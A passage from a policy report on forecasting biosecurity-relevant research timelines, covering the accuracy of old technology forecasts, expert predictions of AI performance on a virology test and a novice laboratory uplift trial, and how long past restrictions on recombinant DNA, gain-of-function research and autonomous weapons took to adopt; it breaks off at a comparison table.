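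Ten real teams would seldom be independent, because they would read the same papers and use the same AI models. If they all relied on the same wrong idea, they would all fail. The true chance that at least one succeeds would lie between 5% and 40%, depending on how much their approaches differed. Newcomers may also be less skilled than the first team and may compete with it for laboratory time.

Anthropic's scenarios omit this effect because they hold the research budget constant. A survey of hours saved per scientist also omits it, because it covers only people who are already scientists. Both can therefore understate how much sooner a field will get a result, even if they correctly measure the help to each researcher. The date can also move later, even as tools improve, if researchers abandon the goal, as the scientists who once hoped to make mirror life largely did.

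## How accurate are long-range forecasts of science?

Every calculation of how much sooner AI will bring a result starts from an estimate of how long the work would take without AI. If that estimate is wrong by decades, a precise figure for the speed-up won't correct the error. A few researchers have tested such estimates by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

### Scoring old forecasts

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that they used a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% of the forecasts received an average rating of "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate.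 The experts gave high marks to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of the lowest marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. The book is ambiguous about to what extent they meant these as predictions, but Muehlhauser concludes that they probably expected about that many to come true. If so, they were right about half as often as they expected.

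Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked whether predicted events had happened close to their forecast dates. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The sample was 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Between 38 and 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

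Mullins, one of the team, later applied the same 30% rule to a different set of forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Of 435 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and the environment, all for ten or more years ahead, about 35% succeeded.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018), two senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much higher figure. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, which received an average score of 0.76 out of 1. Their sources included a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Between four and ten Army scientists scored each forecast, giving full marks if the technology existed in working form anywhere in the world.

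| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Judges rated it "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 on technology | Event came close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, for ten or more years ahead | Event came close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Technology existed by the date | average score 0.76 |

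The results probably differ so much because the researchers counted different things. Kott and Perconti's judges gave full marks to any technology that existed by 2020, even if it had arrived 15 years early. They also ignored the forecasters' caveats, treating "X may be possible if research goes well" as "X will exist". Kott and Perconti's result is therefore mostly about *whether* a technology would arrive, while the lower figures are about *when*, which is what someone deciding when to start a restriction needs to know. Fye and colleagues found the same contrast within their own sample, where experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen and methods based on numerical data were best at predicting the date.

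Kott and Perconti also note that they did not count technologies that arrived without being predicted. They consider these misses as serious as failed predictions, because a country can't prepare for a technology it doesn't see coming. For dangerous research, misses are worse than failed predictions because, although restricting something that never arrives has drawbacks, an unexpected danger may arrive with no restrictions in place.

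### How little anyone can score

Even these results rest on the small share of forecasts that can be checked. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) studied past forecasts for a grantmaking organisation and concluded that little could be learned from them. Many were too vague to check. For example, a group of experts predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can say whether they were right without knowing how accurate a forecast had to be to count as "reliable".

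Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and nobody gave any for the 10-to-30-year range for mirror life. This makes their accuracy hard to judge, because being right half the time is a good record for someone who claimed to be 50% sure but a bad one for someone who claimed to be 90% sure.

A good score may also mean the questions were easy. In a 1981 exercise that Kott and Perconti describe, forecasters sorted 18 possible developments in mental health care into nine that would happen within 30 years and nine that would not. They got 13 right, or 72%, but random guessing would have got about nine right.

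The best-designed tests of forecasters cover much shorter periods. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions, but Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the project that identified them were about events only one to six months away. Their skill may carry over to questions about 2050, but we can't tell from that record whether it does.

### Were the forecasts too early or too late?

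Fye and colleagues found that forecasters' predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for forecasts of ten years or more. These findings are the best evidence against shifting all expert estimates earlier, or all of them later.

But a forecast's error in years is measurable only once the event has happened. Human hibernation still hasn't been achieved, so a prediction of it for 2000 counts as a failure but doesn't affect the average error. The average also omits surprises that nobody forecast. The even balance between early and late forecasts therefore leaves out many of the worst errors on both sides.

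In most of the failed predictions on their list, Kahn and Wiener expected advances too soon. The economist John Kay writes that anyone who had extrapolated from past progress in 1966 would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and medicines. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

Errors grew with distance, even though the success rate in Mullins's results barely changed. It was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for those 11 to 20 years ahead, and 36% for those further off. Under the 30% rule, a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still succeed, while a 30-year forecast could miss by nine. For the success rate to stay about the same while the allowed error tripled, the typical error in years must have grown roughly in proportion to the distance.

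Accuracy fell even faster with forecast length in the study by Fye and colleagues, where long forecasts failed more often despite the larger allowance for error. It isn't clear why the results differ, but Mullins's client chose the documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may have raised the success rate.

Accuracy also varies by field. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields, including health. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with forecasts averaging 0.87 for technologies that handle information and 0.65 for those meant to have physical effects. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because people in 1967 could already see a long, steady trend of falling costs and rising power.

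Forecasts that extend a numerical trend seem to be more accurate in general. In Mullins's sample, 48% of them succeeded, compared with 16% of forecasts based on expert opinion. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so the 16% figure may be unusually low. Still, most estimates of when a dangerous result will arrive rely on expert opinion, because there is no trend to extend for something that has never happened.

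### Fission and fusion

In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in December 1938. Four years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction.

Rutherford was talking about experiments that fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released. He was right that this method was hopeless, but he mistook the one method he knew for the only one possible. Experts on any subject can make the same mistake because they know the existing methods so well.

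Nuclear fusion, the joining of light atoms, has taken longer than forecast. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022, 67 years later, a laboratory in California produced more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. The whole machine still used far more energy than it produced, and fusion does not yet supply any power grid.

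Physicists therefore underestimated one form of nuclear energy and overestimated another within about 20 years. People can cite Rutherford to argue that experts are too cautious, or Bhabha to argue that they promise too much. Most arguments about long-range forecasting that Muehlhauser has seen rely on a few examples chosen to suit the conclusion.

Purdue University's *The Future of Information Technology* shows how lopsided a collection of example forecasts can be. It quotes Rutherford, Lord Kelvin on the impossibility of flying machines, Wilbur Wright on how man would not fly for 50 years, and an admiral who was sure the atomic bomb would never go off, all of whom were too pessimistic. The list also includes a patent official's remark that "everything that can be invented has been invented", which he almost certainly never made. People repeat these quotations because the speakers were so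 wrong, and they rarely collect correct predictions that something would take a long time.

### Mathematics in 2026

A recent example from mathematics will probably become as famous as Rutherford's. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven questions, the Millennium Prize problems, and offered a million dollars for each solution. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved another, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof with Claude.

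Experts had thought such results possible but probably years away. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the forecasts of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives the figure for 2030 as 20%. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035. That question drew only 17 forecasters and set a stricter test, since the AI had to work independently and a journal had to publish the proof.

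The panel may have been right, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But the result should make people trust its estimate less. Suppose an official had thought the true chance by 2030 was equally likely to be 20% or 60%. The event was three times as likely under the higher figure, so now that it has happened, the official should favour 60% by three to one.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, publicly revised his views on AI. In March 2025, he bet at 3 to 1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the year's best few, at a cost similar to a human expert's. Those odds make sense only for someone at least 75% sure. In July 2025, after AI had done well at a contest for school students, he wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison 2025), but that some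 or all of the obstacles might soon be solved. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 he expected to lose the bet. The Riemann proof came 16 months after his July 2025 remark.

The evening before that announcement, someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was still several years away. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that he advised against being sure of such things anymore.

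Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He says the speed of AI's progress in mathematics is a very important reason for this view. In 2023, he says, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers.

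Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had seen the same proofs but expects a longer wait. In the 27 November discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He sees a roughly 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, arguing the other side, puts that chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research without much more computing power or data, which mathematical proofs don't settle.

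An official who heard only "2040" would not guess that Erdil sees a one-in-five chance of a drastic change within about two years.

### Why proofs are a weak guide to laboratories

Mathematics is close to the best case for AI. Alpöge released his proof on a Friday as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. By Saturday, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs. Outside researchers could not settle the A-Lab's claims about new materials nearly as quickly.

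In terms of Amdahl's law, AI can speed up nearly all the work of finding a proof, because none of it has to wait for cells to grow or trees to fruit. The AI also did not have to decide what to look for, because Bernhard Riemann had stated the hypothesis 167 years earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Laboratory scientists constantly have to choose their questions, which is what the AI agents did worst in the LabBench tests.

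In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel argues that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that a system that can solve Millennium problems "can't be my video editor". He still thinks mathematics matters, because AI research also has results that a computer can check. If AI could speed up that research, the resulting better AI would help with everything else, including biology.

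If he is right, a forecaster should expect the thinking in a laboratory project to speed up sooner than most experts assumed in 2025, but that wouldn't be a reason to expect less waiting. Mathematics, like any other famous case, may also be unrepresentative, since people are discussing it because AI succeeded there.

### How wide should a range be?

Suppose the apple breeders' 20-year estimate is about as reliable as the forecasts Mullins checked. Under the 30% rule, it would count as correct if the apple arrived between year 14 and year 26. Only about a third of the forecasts met that standard, so the estimate would have about a one-in-three chance of being correct. A range that is right most of the time would have to be much wider than 14 to 26 years.

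Uncertainty about AI makes the range proportionally wider again. If the breeders' range is 10 to 40 years at today's pace, and AI might make all the work 1.5 to 4 times as fast, the apple could arrive in 2.5 to about 27 years.

The wording of a question can also move a forecast by decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers on when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when all human jobs would be fully automated. The questions sound similar, but the researchers gave much later dates for the second. On average, they estimated a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years and a 10% chance within 20.

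These examples don't justify applying a standard correction to expert forecasts. A government that halved every estimate because Rutherford was too pessimistic would have expected controlled fusion by 1965, while doubling every estimate because fusion took longer than predicted would have left it even less prepared for the proofs of 2026.

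## Did experts foresee how much AI would help in biology?

Two studies have tested experts' forecasts about AI in biology, and the experts were wrong in opposite directions. They expected AI to take at least five years longer than it did to match leading virologists on a written test, but they also expected it to help beginners in a real laboratory far more than it did. Both outcomes became clear within months, so these forecasts are much easier to score than most older technology forecasts.

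### A test that AI passed years early

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Even experts scored only 21.1% on the text-only part, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Most questions in the full test also involve images.

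The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most said after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how well AI already did on the test. In July 2025, the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported that OpenAI's model o3 had matched the best team by April. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 also outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

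Most of the experts who made this mistake had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But the right forecast depended on how fast AI was improving, which biologists have no particular reason to know. The generalists also expected a similar wait, despite their good records on political questions.

The institute also asked the experts how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the institute asked them to suppose that AI had matched the top virology team in a test in early 2026. If the annual risk stayed at 0.3% for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3%. At 1.5% a year, it would be about 14%.

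AI had in fact already matched the top team, but the experts would not necessarily raise their estimate to 1.5% on learning this. People who thought this event was years away may have been imagining a world in which AI had improved at everything. If it happens and little else changes, they can reasonably decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought. Something like this seems to have happened when the institute later asked another group of forecasters a similar question, after o3's result was known, and their median was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because they were different people and the question was slightly broader.

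The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus. They lowered this to 0.4% assuming that AI companies kept their best models private and protected them against misuse, and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By their estimates, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The measures apply to AI models and DNA sales, so a government could adopt them without restricting any field of research. The risk figures are opinions, and the same experts had just been wrong about the test by more than five years.

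### Beginners in a real laboratory

Good answers on a test help a beginner only if the beginner can act on them. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested whether beginners could. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and had their safety filters switched off.

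Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received only safety training and a short course on using AI, so they had to work out for themselves how to do each task and which of the available materials they needed. Three core tasks covered basic skills: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

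Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference of one person.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. On single tasks, where more people succeeded, the AI group usually did better. For example, 69% of the AI group grew cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner.

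After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks, including a warm-up and an extra one at the end. Their best estimate is that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely.

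Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavy users of AI were no better at growing cells than light users, which suggests that asking more questions was not enough.

### Who forecast the trial best?

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median forecasts of 77 people with the actual results. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who all answered before the results were known.

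| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. The organisers were also too optimistic. They had chosen the size of the trial by assuming that about 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without.

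Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result and superforecasters' were closest, though with only 17 virologists the gap between the groups is uncertain. The virologists mainly overestimated beginners, expecting 30% to succeed without any AI, more than four times the true figure. People who have done a procedure for years may find it hard to imagine how often newcomers fail at it.

Of the three groups, the virologists arguably best predicted the effect of AI itself. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, which is close to the best estimate Hong and colleagues reached for the core tasks after combining all their data. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Dividing one median by another is rough, and the true effect is still uncertain, but the ranking of forecasters clearly depends on the question. An official should probably trust the superforecasters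 more on how many beginners could do something, but has less reason to prefer them on how much AI changes that number.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Asked about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 26 of them lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a hypothetical trial in 2026 in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. That result would raise their median estimate to 0.7%. The estimated risk would rise less than fivefold even though the success rate was five times higher with AI, presumably because an outbreak depends on much besides skill.

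Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasters gave answers between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, which shows how closely they agreed but not how sure each of them was.

These forecasts imply very slow change. In a group of 77 people, 7% is about five successes and 11% is eight or nine, compared with four in 2025. The differences between these numbers are probably too small to detect in a trial of the same size, so if the forecasters are right, someone could repeat the trial every year until 2030 and still not know whether AI had become more useful. The change should be obvious, though, if the forecasters are wrong by as much as they were the first time.

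### What went wrong before anyone picked up a pipette

Some people took the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, or skill gained through practice. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. To test these explanations, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published the results in November 2026 in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

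To assemble DNA, participants first had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, working entirely on a computer, before doing anything by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group counted as having asked for the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the lab bench.

The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for a mixture of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, so almost half of the people who had seemed to be on track had gone wrong before the manual work began. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

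AI was often to blame. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, including several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The newer models also handle badly worded questions much better. This matters a lot for beginners, who often don't know the technical terms or which details to mention. Tests like the one o3 passed use clear questions written by experts, so a model can pass them and still handle badly worded questions poorly.

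The reanalysis has limits. Nobody knows whether the people with bad plans would have failed at the bench anyway, and those who chose well may have been more capable to begin with. If better advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That would be a large improvement, but even under these generous assumptions, 35 people with workable plans would still have failed. A newer model's better answers to old questions also don't show what a beginner would do after reading them.

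Both explanations of the trial therefore seem partly right, since poor advice stopped some people and lack of skill stopped others. Only the advice is likely to improve as fast as AI does.

### How hard is laboratory skill to learn?

The second problem may also be smaller than many people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers two very different things. Many students learn within weeks to handle liquids accurately or keep samples clean, but learning to work out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has described before can take years. They think people who treat these skills as a single barrier overestimate how well it protects the public.

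Jia and colleagues work for SecureBio, and Mak also co-wrote the reanalysis, so the two publications are not independent. But part of the trial supports their findings. Its organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor who shows them what healthy cells look like. More than half of the beginners managed it using only the internet.

The trial also gives sceptics some support. Very few people completed all three core tasks, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people attempt the tasks separately. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show that anyone could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project. Kathleen Vogel's point that biological weapons have proved difficult even for well-funded states is about whole projects, so success at single tasks does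 little to answer it.

Much of the disagreement is about which kind of skill the work requires. The argument by Jia and colleagues is persuasive for a procedure that thousands of people already carry out, since practice and good instructions may be enough. It is much weaker for a result that nobody has achieved, which would need expert judgment that Jia and colleagues agree takes years to acquire. AI can't yet supply much of that judgment either, since the best agents Reilly and colleagues tested met only about two in five criteria for deciding what to do next.

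### How long does a trial's result stay useful?

According to METR, which helped run the trial, four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Participants received two of the newer models partway through, one of them only days before the end. Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, six months after the summer, and the reanalysis followed nine months later.

A finding that AI made little difference goes out of date faster than a finding that it helped. If a 2025 model had clearly helped beginners, a later, better one would very probably help them too. We can infer much less about the models of December 2026 from the lack of a clear effect in 2025, especially now that researchers have found specific mistakes that newer models avoid.

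The result for people without AI should stay useful longer because it doesn't depend on which AI model is the latest. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many beginners would succeed using only the internet. About 7% did, and future trials can measure improvement against that figure.

No comparable trial of newer models seems to have appeared. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) compares earlier studies of how much AI helps people with biology. The other hands-on studies it describes had ten participants or fewer. In a computer-based study with 57 beginners, AI made their answers about four times as accurate. That effect is much larger than any seen in hands-on lab work, which fits the contrast between o3's test score and the Active Site trial. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with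 more advanced models as yet to come.

In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site promises to repeat the work, and METR wants such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and thinks later trials could be quicker now that the methods exist.

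Written tests are much cheaper to repeat, but they become less useful over time for a different reason. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology tests no longer provide useful information about new models. The remaining hard tasks are still informative, and recent models have improved most on those. An official who sees an unchanged average score could therefore miss progress on the tasks that matter most.

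### Which forecast does "decades away" resemble?

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what any AI evaluation measured and which claims that supports. The virology test measures answers to written questions, while the Active Site trial measured what beginners could produce in a laboratory. Experts underestimated how soon AI would give good answers, then overestimated how much those answers would help someone doing laboratory work.

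The second mistake may have been partly a reaction to the first. AI had already outscored most virologists on the test when the 77 forecasters made their predictions, and some forecasters probably expected laboratory results to follow. An official who had concluded from the test that experts always underestimate AI would have raised the forecasters' 27% estimate and made it less accurate.

A "decades away" estimate for a dangerous result refers to finished laboratory work, which is closer to what the trial measured than to what the test measured. A record test score therefore doesn't justify halving the whole estimate.

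But the trial isn't a close match either, because its participants were beginners trying to repeat what trained scientists do routinely. A result that is decades away has to be achieved for the first time, almost certainly by a skilled team. Helping experts can bring that date forward, whereas helping beginners increases the number of people who can do known work. That increase matters immediately for hazards that experts can already create, but it matters much less for mirror life, which nobody can create, until experts have succeeded.

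It is unclear whether experts gain more from AI than beginners do. Hong and colleagues point out that trained scientists can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, which many of their participants could not, so the trial may understate how much AI helps experts. But experts also already know much of what a beginner would need to ask. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues had no control group, so it can't settle the question.

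A randomised trial with experts would be better evidence, and METR wants researchers to start piloting designs now. It expects such a trial to be substantially harder than the one with beginners. Experts are more difficult to recruit, and dual-use research needs closer oversight. Judges can check whether a beginner has grown healthy cells, but success is much harder to define for research that nobody has done before.

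## How long does it take to put a restriction in place?

Trials and forecasts help officials estimate the time left before a danger arrives. The safety margin also depends on the lead time between deciding to restrict something and the restriction taking effect. Lead times are easier to study than future discoveries because past decisions and restrictions have known dates.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that ordinary laboratory bacteria might become dangerous if they carried certain genes. Scientists at a 1973 conference raised this concern in a letter published in *Science* that September. In July 1974, eleven researchers led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Biologists generally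 complied.

In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. NIH issued detailed guidelines 16 months later, in June 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as scientists came to think the risks were smaller than they had feared.

The guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH funding. In 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. Fifty years later the guidelines are still "a term and condition of award", according to an NIH summary (2026). Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, did pass a binding ordinance in February 1977, about eight months after its first hearing on the research in June 1976.

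NIH announced in September 2025 that it would modernise these rules. NIH reports that it held six regional listening sessions and published a draft in August 2026. When public comments closed in October, the update had taken 13 months and NIH still had to write the final version.

### Risky pathogen research in the United States

American rules on research that might make pathogens more dangerous have taken longer and changed direction more often. In 2004, a committee of the National Research Council warned that terrorists could misuse ordinary biology and recommended reviewing "experiments of concern". In January 2012, during a public row over bird flu studies, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which lasted a year. That March, eight years after the committee's warning, the government issued its first government-wide policy, which told funding agencies to check their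 projects against a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and seven types of experiment.

In October 2014, the White House paused funding for a narrower group of experiments while officials worked out how to review them. The health department adopted a review framework more than three years later, in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause. In May 2024, the government published a broader policy and gave institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, one day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement within 120 days.

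The replacement policy took 441 days. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. It came 22 years after the National Research Council's warning.

The funding suspension in the same order took effect much faster. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a first notice two days after the order and another, on terminating or suspending projects, six weeks after it. But the speed had a drawback. Agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Critics quoted there object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

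Those projects stay on hold until the new review system is running. The national review body was due by 18 October 2026. The U.S. Government policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, and NIH is working to the shorter one, 17 November. Even on that timetable, a researcher whose project stopped in June 2025 had to wait 17 months before a review could begin under the new rules. Universities and companies have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

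### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Efforts to restrict them show how long a restriction can take when many countries have to agree. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012. A year later, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons, agreed to start discussing them. In 2019 the members adopted non-binding principles.

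After 13 years of talks, the treaty's 128 members agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two years developing "an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. The final text uses the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate". Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) identifies Russia as the country that refused "negotiate", and adds that the instrument's legal status remains open.

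Even a finished treaty takes time to enter into force, because enough countries have to ratify it first. In October 1995, states adopted an earlier protocol to the same convention, banning lasers designed to blind people. It took effect in July 1998. If states agree on a binding text about autonomous weapons by late 2028 and ratify it equally fast, it will take effect in 2031, and only for the countries that join.

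### Mirror life, a case still running

The response to mirror life has been unusually fast. The Asilomar statement against creating it came two months after the December 2024 warning, at a meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference. The US funding ban followed in July 2026. According to Huxiu, no government has yet passed a law against the research.

In June 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked volunteers how governments would respond. Its *Forecasted Questions* gives the crowd's odds as of January 2026 and how much they had changed since two days after the questions opened.

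| What might happen | Deadline | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, EU or British agencies bring mirror biology under dual-use oversight | end of 2030 | 78% | 45% |
| A major international forum formally addresses mirror organisms | end of 2030 | 18% | 63% |
| An export-control list or a national list of controlled agents covers mirror materials | end of 2032 | 46% | 28% |

Such large swings suggest that the June odds came from very few people. The initiative also did not score these questions, so nobody's record depended on answering them well.

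RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will government agencies in the U.S., EU, or UK classify mirror biology* (2025) counts funding restrictions tied to dual-use classifications as a "yes", so the new White House policy appears to meet its terms. Forecasting closed on 1 July 2026, and the White House approved the policy 19 days later. Forecasters had given a "yes" by the end of 2030 a 45% chance, so the outcome is no great surprise, but it came surprisingly early, more than four years before the deadline.

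Part of the explanation is luck. The executive order of May 2025 had already required officials to rewrite the rules on dangerous research, and they could add mirror organisms in a footnote. If scientists had issued their warning in 2027, they might have had to wait for the policy's next review, which could come as late as 2030.

The other two questions depend on slower institutions. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will mirror organisms be formally addressed as a biosecurity concern* (2025) can resolve "yes" based on official proceedings of the Biological Weapons Convention, whose next review conference is likely in 2027. A discussion there would count even if it restricted nothing. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will mirror reagents or products be added to the Australia Group* (2025) sets a harder test because it requires a change to a control list. The change could be made by the Australia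 Group, which coordinates export controls among 42 countries and the EU, or to a national list in the United States, Britain or Canada. Any one of these changes would be enough, yet the crowd gave it only 28% with two extra years. The odds may be low partly because controls on materials could also affect chemists who make mirror molecules for medicines.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, so nobody will update these odds.

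### How the cases compare

| Case | First prominent warning | First voluntary limit | First binding rule | From warning to binding rule |
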